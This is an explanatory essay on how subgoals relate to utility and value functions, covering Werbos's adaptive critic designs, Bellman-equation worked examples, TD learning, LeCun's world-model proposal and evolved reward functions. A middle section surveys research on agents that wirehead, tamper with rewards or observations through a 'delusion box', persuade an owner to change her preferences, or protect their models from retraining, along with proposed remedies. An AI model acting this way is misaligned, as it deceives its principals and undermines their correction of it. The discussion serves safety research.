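# Subgoals and Ultimate Utility: How Tactical Objectives Relate to the Values of a Whole System

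## What is the difference between a goal and the value it serves?

People and animals pursue most things for the sake of something else. Engineers, economists, psychologists and philosophers have all needed to distinguish the result an agent is currently trying to bring about from the standard that makes some outcomes better for it than others. An agent is anything that chooses actions with regard to their results, such as a person, a mouse or a robot. The standard is usually called a utility function. A subgoal is a result that the agent pursues on the way to a better outcome.

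Suppose a hungry woman sees ripe fruit on a branch she cannot reach. She remembers a ladder in the shed and walks away from the tree to fetch it. If asked what her goal was, she could truthfully answer that it was the fruit, the ladder, or getting into a position to pick. Everyday speech uses the word "goal" for all three, which hides the differences between them.

Her *utility function*, written U, measures how good a state or outcome is in itself for her. If only eating the fruit adds to U, then holding the ladder adds nothing, and carrying it may lower U slightly. Her *value function*, written J, measures the total utility she can expect from a situation, now and later. J is higher when she stands under the branch with the ladder than without it, although she is equally hungry in both cases. Getting the ladder to the tree is a *subgoal*, a result she pursues because she expects it to raise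 utility later. It is also an *intention* once she has committed to it and no longer reconsiders the choice at every step.

A change in circumstances can make a goal useless without changing the value it serves. If the wind shakes the fruit to the ground while she is in the shed, her U stays the same because she values fruit as much as before. But having a ladder no longer improves her prospects, so she has no reason to fetch it. If instead a rung has rotted through, the true J of having the ladder is lower than her estimate, and she will discover the error only while climbing.

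### Werbos's claim

In a 2006 chapter, *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, the engineer Paul Werbos based a theory of the brain on the distinction between goals and values. (ADP, or adaptive dynamic programming, is a family of methods for learning to act well over time.) He wrote that when people talk about discrete goals or intentions, usually "we are not talking about the long-term values of the organism" but about "subgoals or tactical values", which serve to bring about better outcomes. The utility function defines what "better" means, and he called it "the foundation of the system as a whole".

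The word "usually" is needed because a goal can name something that U scores directly, as when the woman says she wants to eat the fruit. A tactical goal can still be important. In the 1997 paper *Values, Goals and Utility in an Engineering-Based Theory of Mammalian Intelligence*, Werbos predicted that explicit images of goals play a central role in effective human planning. His claim about where a goal gets its worth does not settle how large a role goals play in planning.

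The claim belongs to a research programme that ran for decades. In a 1968 article, Werbos proposed that a learning machine could approximate dynamic programming, a method from control theory. The method takes in U, calculates J, and picks the actions that lead to high J. In his 1999 talk *What Do Neural Nets and Quantum Theory Tell Us About Mind*, Werbos reckoned that solving most everyday problems exactly this way would take a brain larger than the universe, so the brain has to learn an approximation. He compared U to pain and pleasure, and J to learned hopes and fears.

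By 1972 he had a workable design. Its mathematics included backpropagation, the procedure that most working artificial neural networks now use to learn. Later versions, in 1987, 1997 and 2006, added ways to handle fast muscle control, long stretches of time and complicated surroundings. In every version, the job of the whole system was to learn from experience how to make U as large as possible over the long run. *From ADP to the Brain* (Werbos, 2014) set the mouse as the target and formally defined the task as maximising the expected total of a known utility function in an environment whose laws are unknown and whose state may be only partly visible.

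In a controller built this way, the engineer supplies the utility function U, and the rest of the system learns to maximise it. That brains also work this way is a hypothesis, and Werbos noted that the funding programme behind the mouse target did not assert that optimisation over time is the only principle at work in mammals. When asked why such an optimiser does so many stupid things, he replied that brains start with worse behaviour and learn approximately good behaviour with limited computing resources. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour alone, because a foolish act might come from poor optimisation of a single utility function or from the absence of such a function.

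### State, action, policy, discounting, reward

A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, such as where the woman and the ladder are and whether the fruit is still hanging. U assigns a score to each state. Werbos specified that utility in this sense evaluates the condition of the entire world as the agent represents it, not the usefulness of an object. Strictly, then, the ladder itself has no utility, though states that include it do.

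An *action* is what the agent does in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. J depends on the policy. For example, a ladder under the tree is valuable only to someone who will climb it. Dynamic programming is used to find the J for the best available policy.

J also depends on the weight given to later utility. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility for each step of delay. At 0.9, a unit of utility one step away counts as 0.9, two steps away as 0.81, and ten steps away as about 0.35. Werbos expressed this discount as an interest rate, and a factor of 0.9 corresponds to about 11 per cent per step.

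The J of a state is that state's own U plus the discounted utility that the agent expects to follow. Much of J is present utility while the woman is eating, but all of it is expected future utility while she is carrying the ladder. An example from Werbos shows why an agent should choose its actions by J. Someone stands on a hill, U is height above sea level, and there is a higher mountain in the distance. Every route to the mountain begins by going down, so no route raises U at each step. But if the climb is worth making, there is a route that raises J at each step, including the steps downhill.

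*Reward* is a number that a learning system receives at each step, and the system is trained to maximize its total. Werbos used "utility", "reward" and "reinforcement" interchangeably for this signal. It is better to distinguish utility from reward, because a designer can want one thing and reward another. The two also differ technically. In ADP as Werbos described it, the controller can compute its utility function, so it can score hypothetical states. A learner that only receives rewards has to reach a state to find out its reward, or learn to predict it.

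The reward at a single step can be very uninformative. Lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, include a standard problem in which a car sits in a valley with a motor too weak to drive straight up the slope. The reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, so every position short of the top has the same reward. Only the value function, which here reflects the estimated time remaining, distinguishes them. The slides describe value as "hedonism with foresight". The solution is to reverse up the opposite side to gather speed, a subgoal that takes the car away from the top.

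Werbos uses "utility" for the immediate score, but elsewhere the word sometimes means J, the long-run value. For example, course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use "value or utility" for what is good in the long run and "reward" for what is good immediately.

### Why utility has to be numerical

The woman needs only an order of preference to choose fruit over no fruit, but she needs more when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose she can have a dull apple for certain, or try the ladder for a two-in-three chance of a ripe peach and a one-in-three chance of nothing. Her best choice depends on how much better the peach is, not just on her ranking of peach above apple above nothing.

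Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that it meant anything to say how much utility something has. They held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. The textbook chapter *Preference* gives the example of someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Those choices establish a ranking, but it is hard to see how they could show that tea has twice the utility of coffee.

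John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way around this in the 1940s by letting people choose between gambles, and Werbos illustrated it with dinner. Most people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing. If they are offered a choice between a guaranteed hamburger and a coin flip that gives steak on heads and nothing on tails, many take the hamburger.

Put nothing at 0 and steak at 1. The coin flip is then worth 0.5 on average, and anyone who prefers the sure hamburger must place it above 0.5. So for that person the step from nothing to hamburger is bigger than the step from hamburger to steak. Someone who preferred the coin flip would have the sizes the other way round. Changing the odds makes the measurement finer. If a diner is indifferent between the hamburger and an 80 per cent chance of steak, the hamburger sits at 0.8, and the lower step is four times the upper one.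 The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so a utility of 5 means nothing by itself. The ratio between two steps does not depend on those choices. (The method also needs the diner's choices among gambles to satisfy certain consistency conditions, the axioms of the theory.)

The method has two limitations. First, the cautious diner may simply dislike gambling, and the method combines that dislike with how strongly they prefer one dinner to another. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* therefore warns that this utility is numerical only with respect to lotteries, "not cardinal utility in any other context". Second, J adds up utility over many time steps, but the dinner experiment does not justify adding the utility of Monday's dinner to that of Tuesday's. Offering people gambles over whole weeks of dinners could produce a number for each week, but the ADP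 designs also assume that the weekly number is a discounted sum of daily ones.

### Ends, means and reinforcers

The idea that some things are worth having only for what they lead to is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces a version of it to Aristotle, using a chain of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because their needs get met, and that is good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, at some point the answer has to be that it just is good. Aristotle called the thing at the end of such a chain an end, and what leads to it a means. Other writers call these terminal and instrumental values.

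Not everyone accepts that the chain must stop. John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, and Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Beardsley's conclusion goes too far, because something might be good in its own right even if nobody could know whether it was. The dispute hardly arises for a machine with a supplied U, because the engineer chose where the chain stops. For people, it is still an open objection to the word "foundation". Werbos thought that a sane person has to learn over time what their own U really requires, so on his view people can be wrong about where their chains end.

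Psychologists who study animal learning distinguish primary from secondary reinforcers. Food is a primary reinforcer. A click that regularly comes just before food becomes a secondary one, and the animal will then work to hear it. Werbos likened J to secondary reinforcement. The comparison is fair for how J is learned, but it fits subgoals less well. A subgoal has to help bring about the food, while a click may only signal it, so an animal that learned to make the click itself would still get no food.

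Philosophers long contrasted "instrumental" value with "intrinsic" value. Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that this runs together two different distinctions. The first is whether someone values a thing for its own sake (a final good) or as a means (an instrumental good). The second is whether the thing has its value in itself (intrinsic goodness) or from some other source (extrinsic goodness). Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. People may value it for its own sake, but its value comes from the part it plays in their lives, so it is a final good with extrinsic value.

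What U scores has final value, and what merely leads to it has instrumental value. This distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value, because a utility function can score a relation. For example, it can give points for a ring being the one from the wedding and none for an identical copy.

Langton (2007) used the ring example in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* to show that Korsgaard's scheme needs more categories. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for the ring's own sake or its effects. A utility function over whole states can roughly represent this by counting the ring only in states where the marriage exists. The same method covers what Korsgaard called luxurious instruments, which people value for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. The handsome pan adds to U only while it can still cook, and it also contributes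 to J through its use as a pan.

According to the paper *A Distinction in Value*, states involving such objects get their value from the objects, and it is a mistake to think the objects get their value from the states. U is compatible with either view because it only needs a score for each state, but for the same reason it can't explain why the ring matters.

Langton also distinguished the ways things have value from the ways people value them. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew it. In control terms, its true J was well above everyone's estimate. Her miser, by contrast, values money for its own sake although its worth is instrumental. Werbos's terms allow two explanations. Money may have entered the miser's U, or his U may be ordinary and his learned J for having money may still be high from when he meant to spend it. Both explanations predict the same hoarding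 while the money is good. If the currency became worthless and the miser had time to learn that it buys nothing, the value he places on money should fall if it was a learned J, but not if it was part of his U.

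## How can a learning controller be built around one utility function?

An agent does best to choose its actions by J, so a controller needs a way to calculate it. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the condition that J has to satisfy. Write x for the present state, u for an action and x′ for the state that follows. Then

J(x) = max over actions u of E[ U(x,u) + γJ(x′) ]

U(x,u) is the utility of this step. It can depend on the action as well as the state, since carrying a ladder may be tiring. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, so γJ(x′) is the discounted value of everything after this step. An action may lead to any of several next states, so E averages over them, weighted by probability. "Max" means the agent takes the action with the highest average.

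J appears on both sides of the equation, but the J on the right belongs to a later state. If the task has an end, J is 0 there, and one can calculate every other value backwards from that point. If it has no end, a discount factor below 1 and bounded utility ensure that only one J satisfies the equation.

In his 2006 chapter, Werbos divided the whole bracket by one plus the interest rate, which discounts present utility too. This multiplies every J by the same constant, so it changes no decision.

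### The ladder in numbers

Suppose the hungry woman can eat some berries where she stands, for a utility of 5. Or she can fetch the ladder, carry it to the tree and eat the fruit, for a utility of 10. Fetching and carrying have a utility of 0, and either meal ends the problem. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the fruit gives:

- J(tree) = 10
- J(ladder in hand) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- J(start) = the larger of 5 (berries) and 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 (ladder), so 8.1

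She should leave the berries and fetch the ladder. If the fruit turns out to be half rotten and worth only 2, fetching the ladder is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and the berries are the better choice. The two choices are equally good when the fruit is worth about 6.2.

The subgoal also depends on things other than U. At γ = 0.7, fetching the ladder for the good fruit is worth 4.9, so a less patient woman with the same tastes eats the berries. If there is a one-in-four chance that a rung breaks and she gets nothing, E lowers J(tree) to 7.5 and the value of fetching the ladder to about 6.1, which is still more than the 5 she gets from the berries.

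At the start she compares only two numbers, 5 and 0.9 × J(ladder in hand). If she already has the right J for holding the ladder, she doesn't have to think about the tree. In a 1995 paper on "brain-like intelligent control", Werbos described this as the central result of dynamic programming, which turns a hard problem over many time intervals into a simple problem of short-term maximisation.

### Model, Critic and Action

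A table works for three states, but most real problems have too many states for one. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989) noted in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that a lookup table for J grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Twenty variables with ten levels each need 10²⁰ entries. So a learning controller replaces the table with a function that has far fewer adjustable numbers, such as a neural network.

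Werbos's thesis proposal of 1971–72 described a design with three networks. The *Model* estimates the state of the world from sensory input and predicts how that state will change after a given action. The *Critic* takes a state and outputs an estimate of J. The *Action* network takes a state and outputs an action.

Here is one step with invented numbers. The woman has leaned the ladder against the tree, and the Model estimates that the ladder is 2 metres to the left of the fruit. The Action network outputs a push of half a metre to the right. The Model predicts the ladder's next position, and the Critic outputs a value of J for that position.

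Then the calculation runs backwards, to find out whether a slightly harder push would have been better. Suppose that J in the Critic rises by 2 for each metre closer to the fruit. According to the Model, the ladder drags in the grass, so each extra metre of push moves it only 0.8 metres. Multiplying these and discounting by one step gives 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44 per metre of push. If the effort costs 0.2 in U per metre, the net gain is 1.24. The learning procedure therefore adjusts the weights of the Action network towards a harder push in situations like this one. Backpropagation is an efficient way to carry out this multiplication of derivatives through all three networks, for thousands of weights at once. (Werbos also held that the rules for this backward flow match those Freud proposed for "cathexis", or emotional charge.)

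A simpler kind of controller doesn't use the derivatives. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) describes an "actor-critic" system in which the critic gives the actor a single number, a score for the action it has just taken. The score doesn't indicate which direction would have been better, so the actor has to try alternatives and compare. This works well enough for a handful of possible actions, but when a hundred muscles must be set at once, the derivatives save a great deal of trial and error, provided that the Model correctly predicts how the next state changes with the action.

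### How the Critic learns

The Model learns by comparing its predictions with what happens next. The Critic has no such luxury, since nobody can show it the true J. The method that Werbos published in 1977, *heuristic dynamic programming* (HDP), uses the Bellman equation to make a target. The controller remembers its state at time t and waits one step. It then computes

target = U now + γ × (the Critic's J for the next state)

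and adjusts the Critic's weights so that its J for the remembered state moves towards the target. Say the Critic's estimate is 6 for holding the ladder and 10 for standing under the fruit with it. The target for holding the ladder is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 3 is the *prediction error*, and the Critic's estimate moves part of the way, perhaps to 7.

It may seem suspicious to train a network towards a target that contains its own output. The target is better than the old estimate because it includes one step of real utility. Suppose all estimates begin at 0, and that the controller updates every state once per sweep, always using the values from the sweep before:

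| | J(tree) | J(ladder in hand) | J(start) | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | none preferred |
| After sweep 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | berries |
| After sweep 2 | 10 | 9 | 5 | berries |
| After sweep 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | ladder |

The value of the fruit moves back only one step per sweep, so foresight grows slowly. Werbos later tried to speed this up with subgoals. The controller prefers the berries for two sweeps, even though its U is correct throughout.

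These sweeps cover every state, whether or not the woman is in it. If she learned only from what she did, she would eat the berries on the first day and find them good. She could then keep eating them forever without discovering that a ladder is worth 9. A learner that relies only on its own actions has to try some that currently look worse. A controller with a good Model can try some of these in simulation.

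Researchers in artificial intelligence reached nearly the same rule as HDP by another route, and called it *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. Barto and colleagues credited Werbos with the first proposal they knew of to use such a method for dynamic programming, and traced the earliest use of the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The target in TD learning is the payoff received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Classical dynamic programming requires the payoff function and the probability of each next state, whereas TD learning uses the payoff and next state that actually occurred. Barto and colleagues also cited Sutton's surprising result that a target based partly on the learner's own estimate often predicts the long-run return better than the return from a single complete run. The estimate averages over many runs, which reduces the effect of luck in any one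 of them.

The prediction error can train the actor too. Suppose J(start) is still 5 when the critic has learned that holding the ladder is worth 9. Picking up the ladder brings no immediate utility, but it produces a prediction error of 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1, so the actor becomes more likely to do it again. Borrowing terms from Werbos, Barto called the pursuit of immediate reinforcement alone a "tactical" objective and the pursuit of long-run reinforcement a "strategic" one. If the critic supplies the immediate signal, an actor with a purely tactical objective also serves the strategic one.

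### Learning the slope of J

Werbos found early on that HDP learns too slowly even on systems of moderate size. It has to correct a network with many inputs using a single prediction error, which contains no information about which inputs mattered. If the woman's prospects turn out worse than expected, the reason could be the ladder's position, the soft ground or the state of the fruit.

His answer, developed between 1977 and 1981, was *dual heuristic programming* (DHP). The Action network in the example used only the slope of J, 2 per metre, and not J itself. A Critic can be nearly right about J everywhere and still have badly wrong slopes, just as a road can stay within an inch of its planned height and still be bumpy. So the DHP Critic learns the slopes directly, one for each state variable. Differentiating the Bellman equation gives the target for each slope, which is the slope of U now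 plus the discounted slopes of J at the next step, traced back through the Model. The learner therefore gets one correction per state variable at each step.

The 1995 paper compared these slopes to prices in economics. A price measures what a little more of something would be worth, and an agent with the right prices can make good small decisions without knowing its total wealth. The method needs a Model that it can differentiate and the slope of U as well as its value. It cannot be applied where the state changes in jumps, so it can compute a slope for the distance from ladder to fruit, but not for whether the agent has a ladder.

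Engineers had begun to test these designs by the mid-1990s. Werbos reported a comparison by Wunsch and Prokhorov, of Texas Tech, on a standard aircraft-landing problem. They tested a PID controller, the usual industrial design, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Both this controller and a simple critic design without a Model could land the plane, but both crashed every time once the researchers added noise and shortened the runway by 40 per cent. A design with a Model as well as a Critic crashed in 60 per cent of attempts under these conditions. More advanced designs, in which the Model also helps to train the Critic, as in DHP, later succeeded in 80 per cent. John Jameson tested designs with and without a Model on a simulated robot arm whose state was only partly visible, and could get only the one with a Model to work.

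These results are good evidence that a Model helps when the problem is hard. But they come from an advocate who managed a programme that funded such work, and he gave the percentages without saying how many landings they were based on. They also provide little evidence about tasks that take many different subgoals, since landing a plane is one short manoeuvre.

### Knowing utility and receiving reward

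HDP and TD learning have almost the same target, but Werbos's controller computes the first term from its Model's estimate of the world, while most reinforcement learners receive it from outside as a reward. The best policy for the berries and the fruit is the same either way, but the difference matters once the agent can interfere with the reward.

A button in the shed could produce the same reward signal as eating the fruit, any number of times. For a reward maximiser, pressing it forever would be worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, while the trip to the tree would be worth only 8.1. A controller that computes U from its estimate of the world would value the button at 0, because its Model predicts that after any number of presses the fruit is still on the tree and the woman is still hungry.

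Researchers call the first behaviour *wireheading*, after the rats in a 1954 experiment that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. A natural remedy is to cap the reward signal, so that an agent gains nothing more once it has had enough. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward with a proven limit on the total return, modelled on the way bodies keep hunger or temperature near a set level. A standard learning algorithm still wireheaded. The paper attributed this to the learner, not to what would be optimal under the signal, so a sensible reward function is not enough if the learning process goes wrong.

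The button argument applies to agents that are good at maximising reward. A learner that never presses the button, and has no Model to predict the result, will not learn the value of pressing it.

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that a reinforcement learner's goal, maximising expected reward, does not match human goals. He considered agents that compute utility from their whole history of observations and actions, and agents that are unsure which utility function is right and learn about it. The second kind weights each candidate utility function by its probability.

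Suppose a fruit-picking robot is 60 per cent confident that its owner wants fruit to eat today and 40 per cent confident that she wants it for jam. Picking ripe fruit scores 10 if she wants to eat it and 2 if she wants jam, while picking firm fruit scores 1 and 9 respectively. Ripe fruit therefore has an expected score of 6.8 and firm fruit 4.2. If the robot first spends one step asking her, it can pick the right kind, and with a discount of 0.9 for the delay the expected score is 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9) = 8.64. Asking therefore becomes a subgoal, although neither candidate utility function gives any points for it.

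However, the robot may do better still by persuading its owner. If it treats any answer as the truth, and can persuade her to want fresh fruit, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have this incentive, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a different solution, in which the agent predicts what its owner would have asked for if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, and pursues that. The agent then gains nothing by changing her mind, though it might still press her too hard for information.

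### Can the agent fool its own estimate?

An agent that computes U internally can't cheat by tampering with a reward signal, but it can still tamper with its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that rewrites the agent's observations according to a program the agent chooses, and asked which ideal agents would use it.

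A reward maximiser would use the box, since its reward is part of what it observes. Let p be its confidence that the box exists, and r the average reward it can earn without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). So using the box is better whenever p is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r = 0.5. The agent can reach that level of confidence by exploring.

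An agent with a fixed goal would use the box too, which is more awkward for Dewey's approach. The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper has a known utility function, but the function takes observations as its input, so the quickest way to satisfy it is to have the box display whatever counts as success. Of the paper's agents, only the knowledge-seeking one would leave the box alone, because it can learn nothing about the world from a picture it has programmed itself. The paper gives arguments rather than full proofs, and it assumes agents with unlimited computing power.

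Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the fault lies in scoring observations. He gave the example of his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged that they were reasonably happy. He was scoring his model of the world, and a film of happy dogs would not have changed the score. He proposed an agent that first infers a model from its whole history of observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of that model. Werbos's U works in much the same way.

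He worked through a small case. Three hidden on–off variables run through a repeating cycle, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them flips. The agent observes two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. Doing so doesn't raise its utility, which depends on the third variable as represented in the model, and it stops the agent from noticing flips. After 50 steps of overwritten observations, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the agent has missed at least one flip. The agent therefore keeps its observations intact as a subgoal.

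That answers Ring and Orseau's particular agents, though Hibbard acknowledged limits. He showed it by example and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. In a world without randomness, the agent could stop observing once it had learned the pattern. The designer also has to describe what U is about before the agent has learned any model, in terms such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope that something in the learned model fits the description. An agent with a wrong model can do harm without cheating, as in Hibbard's example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

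Everitt and colleagues found a further difficulty for any controller that keeps learning its Model while its U stays fixed. Suppose the Model represents 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and U gives points when the first number is high. After more training, the Model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The world and U have not changed, but the controller now pursues the opposite outcome. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect its Model from further training. They propose designing the agent to plan as if its present Model will stay in use, which removes that incentive. The design then works only if U is computed from a correct reading of the agent's beliefs.

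So a controller that scores its estimate of the world has no reason to fool itself with a delusion box, as long as the estimate is good and U is attached to the right parts of it. Engineers can arrange that in a problem with three variables. It is much harder when the estimate consists of thousands of unlabeled learned numbers, as it does in modern designs.

### LeCun's design and where it stands

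Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is the best-known recent proposal with this structure. It describes a machine with a learned world model and a module that computes a cost, which is utility with the sign reversed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of this module. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

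In the terms used here, the intrinsic cost is a fixed U and the critic estimates J. Barto made the same distinction in 1995 between a "fixed critic", which provides reinforcement wired in by evolution, and an "adaptive critic", which learns to predict that reinforcement. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun comparing the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation. He also insisted that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. But fixing the cost does not by itself prevent the drift that Everitt and colleagues described, because the world model that provides its input keeps learning.

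Most of the work since 2022 has been on the world model. LeCun's version, a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts a compact internal description of what comes next, called an embedding, rather than every pixel. *VJEPA* (2026) describes planning with such models as a search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to a goal in the space of embeddings.

Closeness is a poor substitute for J, as the woman's trip to the shed shows. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) called the planning ability of these models "limited" and addressed this problem by training the embeddings so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Distance then behaves like a value function. Planning improved significantly on simple control tasks.

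By November 2026 researchers had built planners with several levels, in which the upper levels choose subgoals for the lower ones. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined one that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. It improves its plans by following derivatives back through the world model, much as Werbos's Action network learns. The error measured by carrying out the plans fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 rounds of improvement, but was 23.4 after 90 rounds, even though the predicted error kept falling. The search had begun to find actions that looked good only because the model was wrong about them.

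This problem resembles the delusion box, but it is milder and requires no tampering. Anything that searches hard for a high score from an imperfect Model will tend to find the Model's mistakes. This hurt performance in practice. Three runs of the same planner on the same 50 tasks solved 72 per cent on average, though at least one of the three runs solved 92 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues got better results by using the world model only to pick the best of 100 plans proposed by a separate network, which was trained on recorded movements. This reduced the real error to 20.2 without using derivatives.

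The "critic" in that system is the world model itself, used to rank plans, rather than a learned estimate of J for a fixed intrinsic cost. In all of these planners, the cost is the distance to a goal that somebody has supplied, usually as an image, and nothing scores whether reaching that goal was worthwhile. They have advanced the part of LeCun's design that gets a machine to a goal, but they still lack the hard-wired cost that would give the machine its own reason for going there.

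## Where does an animal's utility function come from?

No engineer writes an animal's utility function the way one writes a controller's. Werbos attributed this function to a part of the brain he called the Primary Motivational System, which scores the state of the world and passes the score to the learning system. Fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and epithalamus, two small regions deep in the brain, are part of the Primary Motivational System and respond to simple variables such as blood sugar and pain.

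The learner can change its J but not its Primary Motivational System. If the hungry woman finds out that the fruit is poisonous, she will stop wanting to eat it, but she will still find hunger unpleasant. Werbos wrote that better understanding can replace what people have learned from experience but "cannot supersede" the Primary Motivational System.

Werbos thought U continues to develop after birth. The system also includes social responses, and he drew on a talk by Allan Schore about imprinting, the process by which a young animal becomes attached to a parent. He thought these responses rely partly on a special kind of memory, separate from any that the learner uses to maximise U. So experience can change what an animal's U scores, but the animal does not make the change to get more utility.

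### Why utility is not fitness

Animal behaviour evolved under selection for reproductive fitness, the tendency to leave offspring that carry on an animal's genes. But an animal's U is not fitness itself, because selection acts over generations and an animal has to learn within one life. A mouse, for example, has to learn what to eat from signals that reach it within seconds or hours.

In *Where does value come from?*, the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield call a related problem the "reward paradox". A reinforcement learner usually receives its reward from outside, like the points in a video game, but nature doesn't give animals rewards in this way. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and something in the animal has to assign it a value.

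Inherited circuits can provide an animal's utility function if they respond to things that usually correlated with fitness in the past. Sweetness is an example, because sweet foods usually contain energy. But hungry animals will also drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. An animal that maximised fitness directly would stop drinking it once it learned that saccharin contains no energy.

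### Which rewards produce the most fitness?

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into a search problem. An agent with some reward function r lives one life in an environment drawn at random from a range of environments, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. A separate fitness function F then scores its whole life history, h. The optimal reward function is the one whose agents have the highest fitness on average:

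r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

The agent learns only from r and never sees F.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. These corners change from one life to the next. The animal gains one point of fitness for every time step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

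The obvious choice is to reward the animal for not being hungry, since that is exactly what fitness counts. Many other reward functions did better. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the animal is hungry nearly all the time. Being thirsty as well lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the animal drank a lot and ate too little.

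The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The animal finds food only in closed boxes, and the food escapes unless the animal eats on the step after opening the box. In one version, no food appears during the first half of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one favoured opening boxes whether or not they held food. An animal with this reward spent the first half of its life opening boxes for no gain in fitness. It was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, whereas an animal whose reward followed fitness alone had to start learning then.

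These results suggest that U and J have different roles. Drinking made eating possible in every environment, so a reward function that included thirst helped every animal. The water's position differed from life to life, so each animal had to learn it as part of its J.

A perfect learner would not need the thirst penalty, because it would work out that drinking leads to eating. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that real agents, because they have limits, benefit from rewards that differ from their designer's goal. One of their tests used a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and doesn't keep track of which corridors it has just checked.

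When its only reward was for eating, the bird found about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than an agent moving at random, which found one about every 170. Sorg and colleagues then added a reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and weighted it almost seven times as heavily as eating. The bird then ate a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of the corridors and planned without limits ate one about every 9. The added reward depends on how long ago the bird last did something, so it supplies a little of the memory that the bird lacks.

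In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The added reward sometimes helped as much as two more steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the added reward made no difference. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. They did not prove this, and they chose to search kinds of reward that they expected to help.

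For animals, evolution takes the place of the designer, so an end for the animal can be a means from the standpoint of selection. ("Means" is a figure of speech here, since selection has no aims.) The simulated animal in the first experiment avoids thirst for its own sake because its reward penalises thirst directly, but the search selected that penalty only because animals with it ate more. So U may be the foundation of everything the animal learns, but the lives of the animal's ancestors explain U itself. U also suits the environments those ancestors lived in, which contained no saccharin.

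### Reward as the relief of need

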